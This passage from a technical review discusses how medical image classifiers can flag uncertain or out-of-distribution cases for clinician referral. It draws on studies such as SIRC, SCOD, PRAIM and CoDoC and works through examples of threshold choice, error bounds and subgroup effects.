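Few medical studies since 2025 seem to have tested both misclassification detection and OOD detection on one model. *CUPID* and the study of neck arteries by Sarafi and colleagues did, and both found that a score could be good at one task and poor at the other. Other recent work on medical images covers only OOD detection, so it doesn't show which score finds ordinary mistakes, but it does show a weakness of the softmax score.

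*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical benchmarks for OOD detection, includes a network that identifies surgical instruments. When the network labelled an image "grasper", its average softmax score was 79% for familiar images and 94% for images from another dataset. It seemed to use "grasper" for any instrument that didn't clearly fit another class. On that other dataset, scores based on the network's output had an average OOD AUROC of 34%, which means that unfamiliar images usually scored as safer than familiar ones.

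A softmax score can be too high on new classes even if the network has perfectly learned the classes it was trained on. Suppose 60% of lesions with a certain appearance are Merkel cell carcinomas, 30% are basal cell carcinomas and 10% are melanomas. A network that has never seen a Merkel cell carcinoma divides its probability between the other two diagnoses, so it reports basal cell carcinoma with a score of 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Another lesion, 60% likely to be a mole and 40% likely to be a melanoma, gets a score of 0.60. A hospital that refers the lowest-scoring lesions first would refer the second before the first, although the classifier has a 60% chance of being right about the second and only a 30% chance of being right about the first. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves more generally that, when new classes are present, the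 best rule for spotting them can be to reject images whose softmax scores are above a threshold that varies from image to image.

A poor OOD detection result isn't always a bad sign, though. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) tested networks designed to become less certain as images move away from the training data. One network trained on blood cell images separated those images almost perfectly from other datasets, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00. Networks trained on images of amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain, had an AUROC below 0.5 on plaque images from a second source. The second source had the same classes, so the networks may have classified many of its images correctly.

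### An input check followed by an error score

Since no single score handles every change well, a hospital could use two. The simplest arrangement is an input check that rejects unfamiliar images, followed by an error score for the images that pass. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* uses the same logic when it requires each answer to pass two thresholds. The alternative is to fuse both measurements into one score with one threshold. This is roughly what each arrangement would do with five images sent to the skin classifier:

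| Image | Input check only | Error score only | Check, then score | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous melanoma, usual camera | Accepts | Refers | Refers | Refers |
| Melanoma that looks exactly like a mole, usual camera | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Mole photographed with a phone, confident right answer | Refers | Accepts | Refers | Accepts unless the photograph is very unusual |
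| Merkel cell carcinoma, confident wrong answer | Refers if it looks unfamiliar | Accepts | Refers if it looks unfamiliar | Refers if it looks unfamiliar enough to outweigh the confidence |
| Chest X-ray sent by mistake | Refers | May accept | Refers | Usually refers |

An input check is most reliable for gross errors like the chest X-ray. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a detector that estimates how common an image's features are among the training images. The detector separated very different medical datasets perfectly. On datasets closer to the training images, its average AUROC was 90%, and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 29% of the outliers.

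False alarms from the two steps also add up. If the input check rejects 5% of familiar images and the error score flags 10% of the rest, clinicians receive 14.5% of the familiar cases. But separate checks are useful because staff can respond to each one differently. An image that fails the input check may need retaking, while an uncertain diagnosis needs a clinician's opinion.

### One score for both

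*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) combines the two tasks in a method called SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination). SIRC starts from the softmax score and lowers it when an image's features look unusual. It is meant to separate correct predictions on familiar images from the cases a clinician should see, which include both ordinary mistakes and images from new classes.

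They first examined why OOD methods do badly at this. They tested the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, on a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. It was better than the softmax score at separating familiar photographs from those in iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. But it was no better at separating the iNaturalist photographs from the familiar ones that the model classified correctly (AUROC of 94.1%, compared with 94.2% for softmax). Its apparent advantage came from giving misclassified familiar photographs scores closer to those of correctly classified ones, which OOD benchmarks reward.

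SIRC combines a softmax score S₁ with a second score S₂ that is lower for unusual images:

C = −(S₁max − S₁) × (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

S₁max is the highest possible value of S₁, which is 1 for the softmax score. The first bracket is therefore the classifier's doubt, and the second multiplies that doubt when S₂ is low. Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the average S₂ of familiar images, and b to one divided by the standard deviation. Neither setting requires any outliers. Here is the effect on four invented images:

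| Softmax score | S₂, in standard deviations from the average | Doubt | Multiplier | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.95 | −3 | 0.05 | 2.0 | −0.10 |
| 0.95 | −5 | 0.05 | 8.4 | −0.42 |
| 0.999 | −5 | 0.001 | 8.4 | −0.01 |

For images with typical features, the multiplier stays close to 1, so SIRC ranks them almost as the softmax score would. The last row shows a weakness of SIRC. When the classifier has almost no doubt, multiplying that doubt by eight still leaves very little, so SIRC would accept that image before the ordinary one in the first row. SIRC could therefore accept confident answers about unseen classes, such as the "grasper" labels.

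In the tests on ResNet-50, S₂ was based on the residual, the leftover part of an image's features that CANARY also uses. The right-hand column is an average over nine sets of outliers:

| Score | AUROC, mistakes against right answers | AUROC, outliers against right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Energy | 82.1% | 92.1% |
| ViM (energy plus residual) | 80.6% | 92.3% |
| Residual alone | 47.6% | 58.5% |
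| SIRC (softmax score and residual) | Over 90.2% | 92.6% |

SIRC detected outliers slightly better and errors almost as well. It was also fairly safe when the second score was useless. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual alone was worse than guessing. Adding it to the energy score, as ViM does, raised the share of outliers accepted from 14% to 45%, at a threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions. A version of SIRC that uses entropy instead of the softmax score lost less than one percentage point. The study used medical images only as outliers for a classifier of everyday photographs, so it can't show how well SIRC detects a medical classifier's mistakes. CANARY, by Shin and Kim, instead compares the residual only with those of the predicted class.

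### The best possible combination

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, work out what an ideal combined score would be. Suppose a hospital wants to accept at least a share t of familiar images and to minimise

(1 − α) × error rate among accepted familiar images + α × share of outliers accepted

where α, between 0 and 1, says how much it minds accepting an outlier. The best rule refers images with a high value of

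s(x) = r(x) + (α t / (1 − α)) × g(x)

Here r(x) is the conditional risk, the ideal score for detecting ordinary mistakes, and g(x) is the density ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), the ideal score for detecting outliers. For every familiar image like x that the hospital accepts, it also accepts outliers in proportion to g(x). The weight expresses the harm of accepting those outliers in the same units as a mistake.

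The formula reveals a flaw in using two separate thresholds. Let α be 0.5 and t be 0.9, so that the weight is 0.9, and suppose the hospital refers any case with a risk above 0.20 or a density ratio above 0.25:

| Lesion | Risk, r | Density ratio, g | Two thresholds | Combined score, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | 0 | Refer | 0.21 |
| B | 0.19 | 0.20 | Accept | 0.37 |

Lesion B narrowly passes both checks, although it's the worse one to accept. A combined score would refer B before A.

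SIRC does not follow this formula, and Franc and colleagues prove that it falls short of the best rule when its two inputs are the true risk and the true density ratio. Yet Xia and Bouganis found that simply adding their two scores made error detection worse. Both findings can be right, because a real residual is only a crude substitute for the density ratio, and the proof does not cover adding such substitutes. Franc and colleagues also confirm that SIRC performs very well in practice.

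The density ratio is hard to estimate. Franc and colleagues prove that no method can learn a near-optimal rule for every possible type of outlier from familiar images alone, however many it has. Their own method, POSCOD, also uses an unlabelled mixture of familiar images and outliers. It learns to distinguish this mixture from the training images and derives the density ratio from the result. In their experiments, it outperformed SIRC and the OOD methods. Developers or hospitals could collect such a mixture by recording the images that arrive after installation, without paying specialists to label them, but the outliers at one hospital may not resemble those at another.

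### The same threshold at another hospital

Even a hospital that keeps the same classifier, score and threshold may get a different error rate from the one its developers measured. Let e be the classifier's error rate, m the share of its mistakes that the threshold accepts, and c the share of its right answers that it accepts. The error rate among accepted cases is

e m / (e m + (1 − e) c)

All three quantities can change. The table below uses the CAMELYON accuracies and error AUROCs for the softmax score, along with the bell-curve approximation from earlier. It assumes that the threshold goes on accepting 95% of right answers:

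| | Original hospitals | New hospital, if the ranking were as good as before | New hospital, with the weaker ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's error rate | 0.4% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| Share of mistakes accepted | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| Error rate among accepted cases | 0.04% | 2.1% | 12.8% |

The loss of accuracy alone makes accepted mistakes about fifty times as common, and the weaker ranking multiplies their rate by another six. In practice, the scores of correct answers would probably change too, so these figures are only illustrative.

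Calibration doesn't protect against this, because it can also fail at the new site. The vision transformer's ECE was 0.00 at the original hospitals, to two decimal places, and 0.14 at the new one. If the network was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence at the new hospital was about 97%, compared with an accuracy of 83%.

Formal guarantees have the same limit. Jaeger and colleagues used a method that picks a threshold from validation images and guarantees, with a chosen probability, that at most 15% of accepted answers are wrong. The guarantee held on ordinary CIFAR-100 photographs but began to fail as the corruption added to them increased, because it assumes that new images come from the same population as the validation images.

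The error rate can change even if every image looks familiar. Suppose a threshold leads to these outcomes at any hospital:

| | Accepted, right | Accepted, wrong | Referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients | 80% | 2% | 18% |
| Patients with the disease | 60% | 10% | 30% |

A screening clinic where 5% of patients have the disease and a specialist clinic where 30% do would then get different results:

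| | Screening clinic | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Cases accepted | 81% | 78% |
| Error rate among accepted cases | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| Share of accepted "healthy" answers that miss the disease | 0.7% | 5.1% |

An accepted "healthy" answer is nearly eight times as likely to be wrong at the specialist clinic. An input check would not detect this, because no single image is unusual, and the referral rate rises by only three percentage points. The clinic could find the increase in errors only by checking the classifier's answers against confirmed diagnoses of its own patients.

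## Does referring uncertain cases to clinicians make diagnosis safer?

The argument for referral depends on three claims: that the classifier makes fewer mistakes on the cases it keeps, that clinicians correct the mistakes in the cases they receive, and that patients fare better as a result. The second and third claims can each be false even if the one before is true, and most studies test only the first.

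Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong. The hospital refers the 200 images with the lowest confidence, which include 60 of the mistakes. Accuracy on the 800 accepted images rises from 90% to 95%, but the total number of errors depends on the clinicians:

| Clinicians' accuracy on the 200 referred images | Clinicians' errors | Accepted classifier errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
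| 95% | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 90% | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 70% | 60 | 40 | 100 |

In the last row, referral doesn't reduce errors compared with using the classifier alone, because the clinicians and the classifier each get 70% of the referred images right. At a hospital where clinicians used to read all 1,000 images, referral reduces errors only if they would have got more than 40 of the 800 accepted images wrong.

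### Fewer mistakes on the accepted cases

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, tested the first claim on diabetic retinopathy. Their network classified photographs as showing any retinopathy or none, and they measured uncertainty as the spread of its outputs under Monte Carlo dropout. On the main test set of 53,576 photographs, referring the most uncertain 20% raised accuracy on the rest from about 87% to at least 90%, whereas referring a random 20% left it at about 87%.

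The gain also appeared for more advanced disease and on a separate set of 1,200 photographs. Referring 30% of cases raised the AUROC for detecting moderate or worse retinopathy from 0.927 to 0.956 on the main test set and from 0.955 to 0.978 on the separate set.

The plain softmax output did much worse in this study. For mild disease, using it to refer up to about 30% of cases was worse than referring cases at random. Bernhardt and colleagues found no consistent advantage for dropout in their 2022 benchmark, which also included retinal photographs. The results may differ partly because the 2017 comparison measured how well the network separated diseased from healthy eyes among the remaining cases, not how well it ranked its own mistakes. No clinician read the referred photographs in the 2017 study, so it did not test the second claim.

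*Automated identification of uncertain cases in deep learning-based classification* (Budenkotte, Apostolova and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for classifying dopamine transporter scans, which help doctors diagnose Parkinson's disease. The system first classifies each scan as normal or abnormal by a vote among five networks. Two more groups of networks then classify the same scan, one trained to miss as little disease as possible and the other to raise as few false alarms as possible. If these two groups give different results, the system flags the scan as uncertain.

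| Test scans | Classifier's mistakes | Mistakes flagged | Share of all scans flagged | Accuracy on all scans | Accuracy on unflagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training scans | 10 of 490 | 9 | 4.3% | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| Same hospital, sharper camera | 38 of 640 | 20 | 3.9% | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Separate Parkinson's research project | 13 of 645 | 12 | 6.5% | 98.0% | 99.8% |

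These are good results for so few flags, although detecting nine out of ten mistakes is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Results were worse with the sharper camera, where 37 of the 38 mistakes were abnormal scans that the classifier called normal, so at least 17 of the 18 unflagged mistakes were missed disease. Budenkotte and colleagues expect careful reading of the flagged scans to improve diagnosis, but leave testing this to future prospective studies.

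### Dividing the work between AI and radiologists

Researchers can test the second claim by simulation if they have clinicians' own readings of the same images. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) did this in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, using readings from the German mammography programme. Their network gave each examination a score from 0 to 1. The system classified examinations that scored below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious. For those in between, the simulation used the decision a radiologist had made at the time.

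The strictest test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two screening sites that had supplied no training images:

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI when confident, radiologist otherwise | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI was worse than the radiologists overall, but combining the two was better than using either alone. This was possible because the AI outperformed the radiologists on the examinations it classified with high confidence, and the simulation referred the rest to the radiologists.

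The simulation assumed that radiologists would never overrule a confident AI answer and would read the other examinations as before. It also counted only cancers that the screening programme had found, so a cancer that both original readers missed could not be counted as an error by the AI or the radiologist. It used a single radiologist as the comparison, although German screening uses two. Vara, which makes the system, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

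Clinicians may not do better than the AI on cases where its confidence score is low. CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow) tries to learn where clinicians have the advantage. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC uses the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis for each past case, and needs no access to the images or the AI's internal workings.

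CoDoC uses these to estimate how often the AI and the clinician are right at each score. For example, a set of past cases might include 200 women with cancer and 9,800 healthy women. In 100 of these cases, the score is just above the AI's decision threshold, so the AI reports cancer in all 100, but only 20 of the women have it. The radiologists found 15 of those 20 cancers and correctly cleared 70 of the 80 healthy women.

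Deferring these cases to clinicians would result in five more missed cancers, lowering sensitivity by 2.5 percentage points, and 70 more correct all-clears, raising specificity by 0.7 points. The AI should keep the cases if its developers weight sensitivity and specificity equally, but defer them if they give specificity four times as much weight. A system that refers cases using an ordinary uncertainty score would defer them under either weighting, because they lie close to the threshold.

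Deferral systems often have few cancers to learn from. The UK data used to fit CoDoC included only 243. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores, so that a handful of cases can't determine the scores at which deferral starts and stops.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months:

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
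|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Standard double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The sensitivities are lower than in the German study because they include cancers that emerged after screening. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) reports a 25% reduction in false positives, but the rounded figures in the last column of the preprint's results correspond to a reduction of about 20%. One of the two American tests included only about 30 cancers, too few to estimate sensitivity precisely.

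On chest X-rays from a tuberculosis screening programme, CoDoC improved specificity for only three of five commercial AI systems. Dvijotham and colleagues show that no rule based on the confidence score could have brought a significant improvement for the other two.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) applies the idea to liver scarring. The radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. Dividing the cases between them cut the number radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%, with satisfactory accuracy.

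All of these test the second claim on stored data. Dvijotham and Cemgil call their research "purely theoretical" and say it did not take place in real clinical settings. A radiologist who knows that the AI has already removed the easy cases may read the remaining ones differently.

### What happened in a real screening programme

The closest thing to a real-world test is PRAIM, a study of the Vara system in German mammography screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists still read every examination. The software tagged examinations that it classified as normal with high confidence. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the software classified it as suspicious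 with high confidence, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. Uncertain examinations got neither a tag nor an alert.

With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests with AI support, compared with 38.3 without it.

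These figures are adjusted because the examinations were not randomly assigned. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each one, and some used it for examinations tagged normal and then switched to other software for the rest. To adjust for this, Eisemann and colleagues gave more weight to examinations that could plausibly have ended up in either group. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without it, and the recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 compared with 38.4. A check with a sham intervention found almost no difference in detection, as it should, but a randomised trial would be more convincing.

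Most of the benefit probably came from the alerts. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them and changed their assessment in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women. A second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. The AI was therefore most useful when it was confident and the radiologist had missed something. PRAIM supports dividing cases by confidence, but it can't show whether marking a case as uncertain helps the radiologist who reads it.

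The third claim remains open. Detection rose by one cancer per 1,000 women, but 0.6 of that increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Earlier treatment may have helped some of these women, while others may have had treatment they didn't need. Eisemann and colleagues expect to learn more from two to three years of follow-up, including how many cancers appear between screening rounds.

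MASAI, a randomised trial, used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, but it sorted women by their risk of cancer, not by how uncertain the AI was. The 2026 reader study *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* used the AI as one of two readers and sent their disagreements to arbitration, so it didn't test referral by uncertainty either.

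There seems to be no prospective trial that refers cases to clinicians based on an uncertainty score and then follows the patients. Loftus, Shickel and colleagues reviewed 30 studies in *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare* (2022) and noted that researchers had rarely used uncertainty estimates to build trust among clinicians or patients. In their 2026 chest X-ray study, Hauke and colleagues gave the warnings to an AI agent and left validation with human clinicians to future work.

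### Why referral can disappoint

Images that are hard for a classifier are often hard for people too. Three specialists had each read the first set of Budenkotte and colleagues' dopamine scans twice. Their six readings differed on only 38 of the 490 scans, but these included 15 of the 21 that the system flagged. One more reading of such a scan may only add another opinion. Budenkotte and colleagues suggest the reader could instead call the scan inconclusive and recommend a follow-up scan. They cite a study in which about 70% of patients with an inconclusive scan had a clearly normal one at follow-up, while about 20% had clearly got worse.

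The retinal photographs show a similar pattern. The most uncertain cases were mainly those next to the boundary between "healthy" and "diseased", where one step on the grading scale changes the answer. Uncertain photographs also came more often from patients with one healthy and one diseased eye. At one threshold, these patients accounted for nearly 20% of the referred photographs and about 8% of those not referred. Specialists might agree that such patients need further examination, but reviewing the same photograph may not settle the diagnosis.

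Another problem is that the clinician may see the classifier's answer. Tschandl and colleagues found in 2020 that wrong AI predictions about skin lesions could mislead even experts, and a low-confidence case is where the prediction is most likely to be wrong. Return to the hospital with 1,000 images, and suppose the task has two classes. Clinicians are right 90% of the time on both the confident and the uncertain cases, and their mistakes are independent of the classifier's. When they see an answer that differs from their own, they adopt it one time in five:

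| | 800 confident cases | 200 uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' errors without the AI's answer | 80 | 20 |
| Errors they correct by switching | 15 | 3 |
| New errors they make by switching | 7 | 11 |
| Clinicians' errors after seeing the AI's answer | 72 | 28 |

Clinicians' willingness to follow the classifier helps on confident cases but does harm on uncertain ones. That is a good reason to hide the classifier's answer when referring a case, at least until the clinician has made a first assessment. In the German mammography system, for example, alerts appear only after the radiologist's own assessment.

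Flags can also distract clinicians. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine*, a 2024 review, warns that interruptions, including AI alerts, fragment doctors' work and lead to workarounds and errors. Even a good detector flags many correct answers. In the first set of dopamine scans, the classifier had been right about 12 of the 21 flagged cases. In PRAIM, the software triggered alerts for only 1.5% of examinations, yet radiologists rejected 52% of the alerts they saw. Some of these rejections may have spared women needless tests and others may have missed a cancer, but only follow-up can show which.

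The opposite risk is that clinicians relax when the AI sees no problem. Radiologists in PRAIM spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag or alert. This could be harmless, since normal mammograms are usually quicker to read. But the software also computed tags for the control group without showing them, which allows a rough comparison:

| Examinations that the AI considered normal | Tag visible to at least one radiologist | Tag hidden |
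|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

If radiologists had found cancers in the first group at the same rate as when the tag was hidden, they would have found about 36 instead of 20. They might have overlooked the other 16 because of the tag. However, the difference is barely larger than chance would explain, and the comparison doesn't adjust for who read which examinations. The radiologists also sent just as many tagged examinations to a consensus conference, which is evidence against a general loss of vigilance. Even if the tags caused all 16 misses, the alerts led to far more diagnoses than that.

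### Some patients may benefit less

Referring uncertain cases to clinicians can raise average accuracy without improving it for some groups of patients. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones et al., 2020) describes this problem. It is most serious when a classifier relies on a shortcut, like the one that recognises a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it and so misses untreated patients.

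To put numbers on this, give each prediction a margin, which is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Its size is the classifier's confidence, and the hospital refers every case whose margin is between −1 and 1. Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for patients with a drain and on −0.25 for those without. Per 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung in each group, this gives:

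| | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without referral | 84% | 40% |
| Cases referred | 477 | 668 |
| Right answers accepted | 500 | 106 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 23 | 227 |
| Accuracy on accepted cases | 96% | 32% |

The gap in accuracy grows from 44 percentage points to 64, and the accepted answers for untreated patients are less accurate than before. A stricter threshold doesn't fix this. If the hospital refers every case with a margin between −2 and 2, accuracy on the remaining untreated patients falls to 23%, because the classifier's most confident answers about this group are the least accurate.

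Accuracy on accepted cases doesn't account for the errors that referral prevents. Without referral, the classifier would have missed 599 of the 1,000 untreated patients; with it, the classifier misses 227. If clinicians diagnose all the referred patients correctly, both groups are safer, but untreated patients go from about four times as likely to be missed as treated patients to ten times as likely. Untreated patients also depend much more on the clinicians, so they suffer most if the clinicians are rushed or the images are hard to read.

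Mammography studies have looked for uneven effects across patient groups, with fairly reassuring results. An early system in *MAMMO* (2018) tended to handle younger women and those with less dense breasts automatically, leaving more complex cases to radiologists. In the 2022 German simulation, letting the AI make every decision lowered sensitivity for several clinical subgroups, but letting it decide only the confident cases did not significantly lower sensitivity in any subgroup. In PRAIM, the estimated increase in cancer detection was 19% for women with dense breasts and 17% for other women. By age, it was 12% for women in their fifties and 23% for those in their sixties. Each estimate has a wide uncertainty range, and comparisons by breast density or age may miss a shortcut that affects some other group.

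Jones and colleagues also tested a remedy. They trained the classifier to perform about equally well on every group before adding a referral rule, and referral then improved accuracy for each group. This method requires developers to know which groups to protect during training. In the collapsed-lung example, someone has to record which patients had a drain.

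## How should a threshold be set, and the system checked before and during use?

A hospital that plans to refer uncertain cases has to choose a threshold, test it on its own patients and keep checking it after launch. The test is only convincing if staff chose the threshold before they saw the results.

### Which mistakes matter most?

The first step is to list the mistakes the classifier can make and what happens to the patient after each one. A missed disease should usually count for more than a false alarm, so negative reports probably need a stricter threshold. To help weigh a mistake, clinicians can be asked how many extra referred scans they would read to avoid accepting one wrong answer.

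*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to set the threshold. A hospital can cap the error rate among accepted cases and accept as many as that cap allows, or it can fix the share of cases to accept and minimize the error rate among them. The second way suits a hospital whose clinicians only have time to review a certain number of extra scans.

### A service with 10,000 scans

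Imagine a service that receives 10,000 scans a year. Its classifier gets 8% of them wrong, and at the current threshold its confidence score flags 20% of the right answers and misses 60% of the mistakes:

| | Right answers | Mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 7,360 | 480 | 7,840 |
| Referred | 1,840 | 320 | 2,160 |

Clinicians read 2,160 scans, or about nine per working day, and the classifier is wrong on 15% of them. The error rate among accepted scans falls from 8% to 6.1%. This is a modest gain for the work involved, since clinicians read almost seven scans for every mistake they could correct.

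To catch more mistakes with the same score, the service has to refer more scans. The next table shows the estimated effect, using the bell-curve approximation from earlier. The example score has an error AUROC of about 0.66, which Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues measured for the softmax score on retinopathy.

| Right answers flagged | Mistakes missed | Scans referred | Mistakes accepted | Error rate among accepted scans |
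|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 1,115 | 605 | 6.8% |
| 20% | 60% | 2,160 | 480 | 6.1% |
| 40% | 37% | 4,185 | 295 | 5.1% |
| 60% | 20% | 6,160 | 160 | 4.2% |

Flagging 40% of correct answers instead of 20% nearly doubles the workload but lowers the error rate by only one percentage point. To keep the error rate at or below 1%, the hospital would have to refer more than 99% of its scans, so this score isn't useful for meeting that target.

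The choice among these settings depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose clinicians correct every mistake they receive, and one referral counts as one unit of cost:

| Right answers flagged | Total cost if an accepted mistake costs 10 referrals | Total cost if it costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,165 | 13,215 |
| 20% | 6,960 | 11,760 |
| 40% | 7,135 | 10,085 |
| 60% | 7,760 | 9,360 |
| Clinicians read everything | 10,000 | 10,000 |

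If a mistake is as bad as ten referrals, flagging 20% of right answers is the best of these options. If it is as bad as 20, flagging 60% is best, but only slightly better than having clinicians read every scan. A hospital that weighs mistakes this heavily might reasonably decide not to automate at all.

A better score would help more than a different threshold. If the score missed 30% of the mistakes instead of 60%, while still flagging 20% of right answers, clinicians would read 2,400 scans and the error rate among accepted scans would be 3.2%.

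### Local cases and a fair comparison

These percentages depend on the hospital's own scanners and patients, so it needs to measure them on its own cases, with reliable diagnoses, rather than take them from a brochure. A random or consecutive sample is best, since a sample of interesting cases would contain too many difficult ones. If the disease is rare, staff can add diseased cases, as long as they reweight the results to match the usual mix of patients.

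The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for manufacturers, recommends similar precautions. Manufacturers should describe how they established the reference diagnosis, how uncertain it is and how much the clinicians who set it disagreed. Those clinicians should not see the device's output. Test images should generally come from different sites than the training images, and the agency suggests that at least three diverse US sites may be appropriate. These recommendations cover testing before a product goes on sale, so a hospital outside those sites still needs its own test.

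Staff then compare the candidate scores, using the softmax score as the baseline. All the scores should rank the same classifier's answers. The score that performed best elsewhere may not perform best locally. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 218 papers on uncertainty in medical imaging, which found that no method consistently performed best across clinical applications.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) compared the softmax score with Monte Carlo dropout on everyday photographs. The two performed nearly identically on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, with 60% of the images accepted, the error rate was 10% with the softmax score and over 20% with dropout.

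Local comparisons are often imprecise. A sample of 1,000 scans from the example service would include about 80 mistakes, so a measured error AUROC of 0.66 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.72. A gain of one or two points over the softmax score would be hard to confirm. With a difference that small, the softmax score is the sensible default because it requires no extra computation.

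### Choosing on one set, testing on another

The hospital should divide its labelled cases into two sets, keeping all the images of any one patient in the same set. It should use the first set to choose the score and the threshold, and the second only to measure how well they work. If staff tried 50 thresholds on one set of cases and reported the best result from that same set, some of the apparent success would be due to chance.

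The second set also allows the hospital to put an upper bound on the selective risk, the error rate among accepted cases. The simplest case is a test with no mistakes. Suppose the classifier got all 300 accepted cases in the test set right. If its true error rate on such cases were b, the chance of seeing no mistakes would be (1 − b)³⁰⁰. Setting this chance to 5% gives

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

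If a sample of 300 cases contains no mistakes, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%, because a higher rate would produce at least one mistake in more than 95% of such samples. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a good approximation of this bound.

If the classifier made k mistakes in n accepted cases, the bound is the value of b that solves

sum over j from 0 to k of C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05

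where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. The left side is the chance of seeing k mistakes or fewer when the true rate is b. One mistake in 300 gives a bound of 1.6%, and three mistakes give 2.6%.

For the 10,000-scan service, a test set of 1,000 scans would have about 784 accepted cases, including 48 mistakes. The measured error rate would be 6.1%, with an upper bound of 7.7%, so even a test of this size could barely show that referral had brought the error rate below the original 8%.

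Geifman and El-Yaniv's own method chooses the threshold and computes the bound from a single set of cases. It takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target error rate and an acceptable chance of failure, δ:

1. Sort the labelled cases by confidence.
2. Try a threshold in the middle of the list and compute the upper bound for the cases above it.
3. If the bound is below the target, try a looser threshold next. Otherwise, try a stricter one.
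4. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time, until the search ends. Report the final threshold and its bound.

Because the method searches through several thresholds and tests them on the same cases, each bound has to be more cautious. With 1,000 cases the search takes ten steps, and Geifman and El-Yaniv divide δ by the number of steps. For an overall δ of 5%, each bound then has to hold with a probability of 99.5%. With no mistakes in 300 accepted cases, this raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.8%.

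They tried the method on CIFAR-10 with a network that was about 93.5% accurate. They used roughly 5,000 images to find the threshold and another 5,000 to check it, and set δ to 0.1%:

| Target error rate | Bound | Error rate on new images | Share of new images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.92% | 79% |
| 2% | 1.99% | 1.49% | 85% |
| 5% | 4.91% | 4.86% | 96% |

The bounds held in all six CIFAR-10 tests. They are valid even if the confidence score is poor, but a poor score may make the target error rate unreachable. A hospital that wanted an error rate below 1% might then learn only that it is below 5%.

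### Conformal risk control

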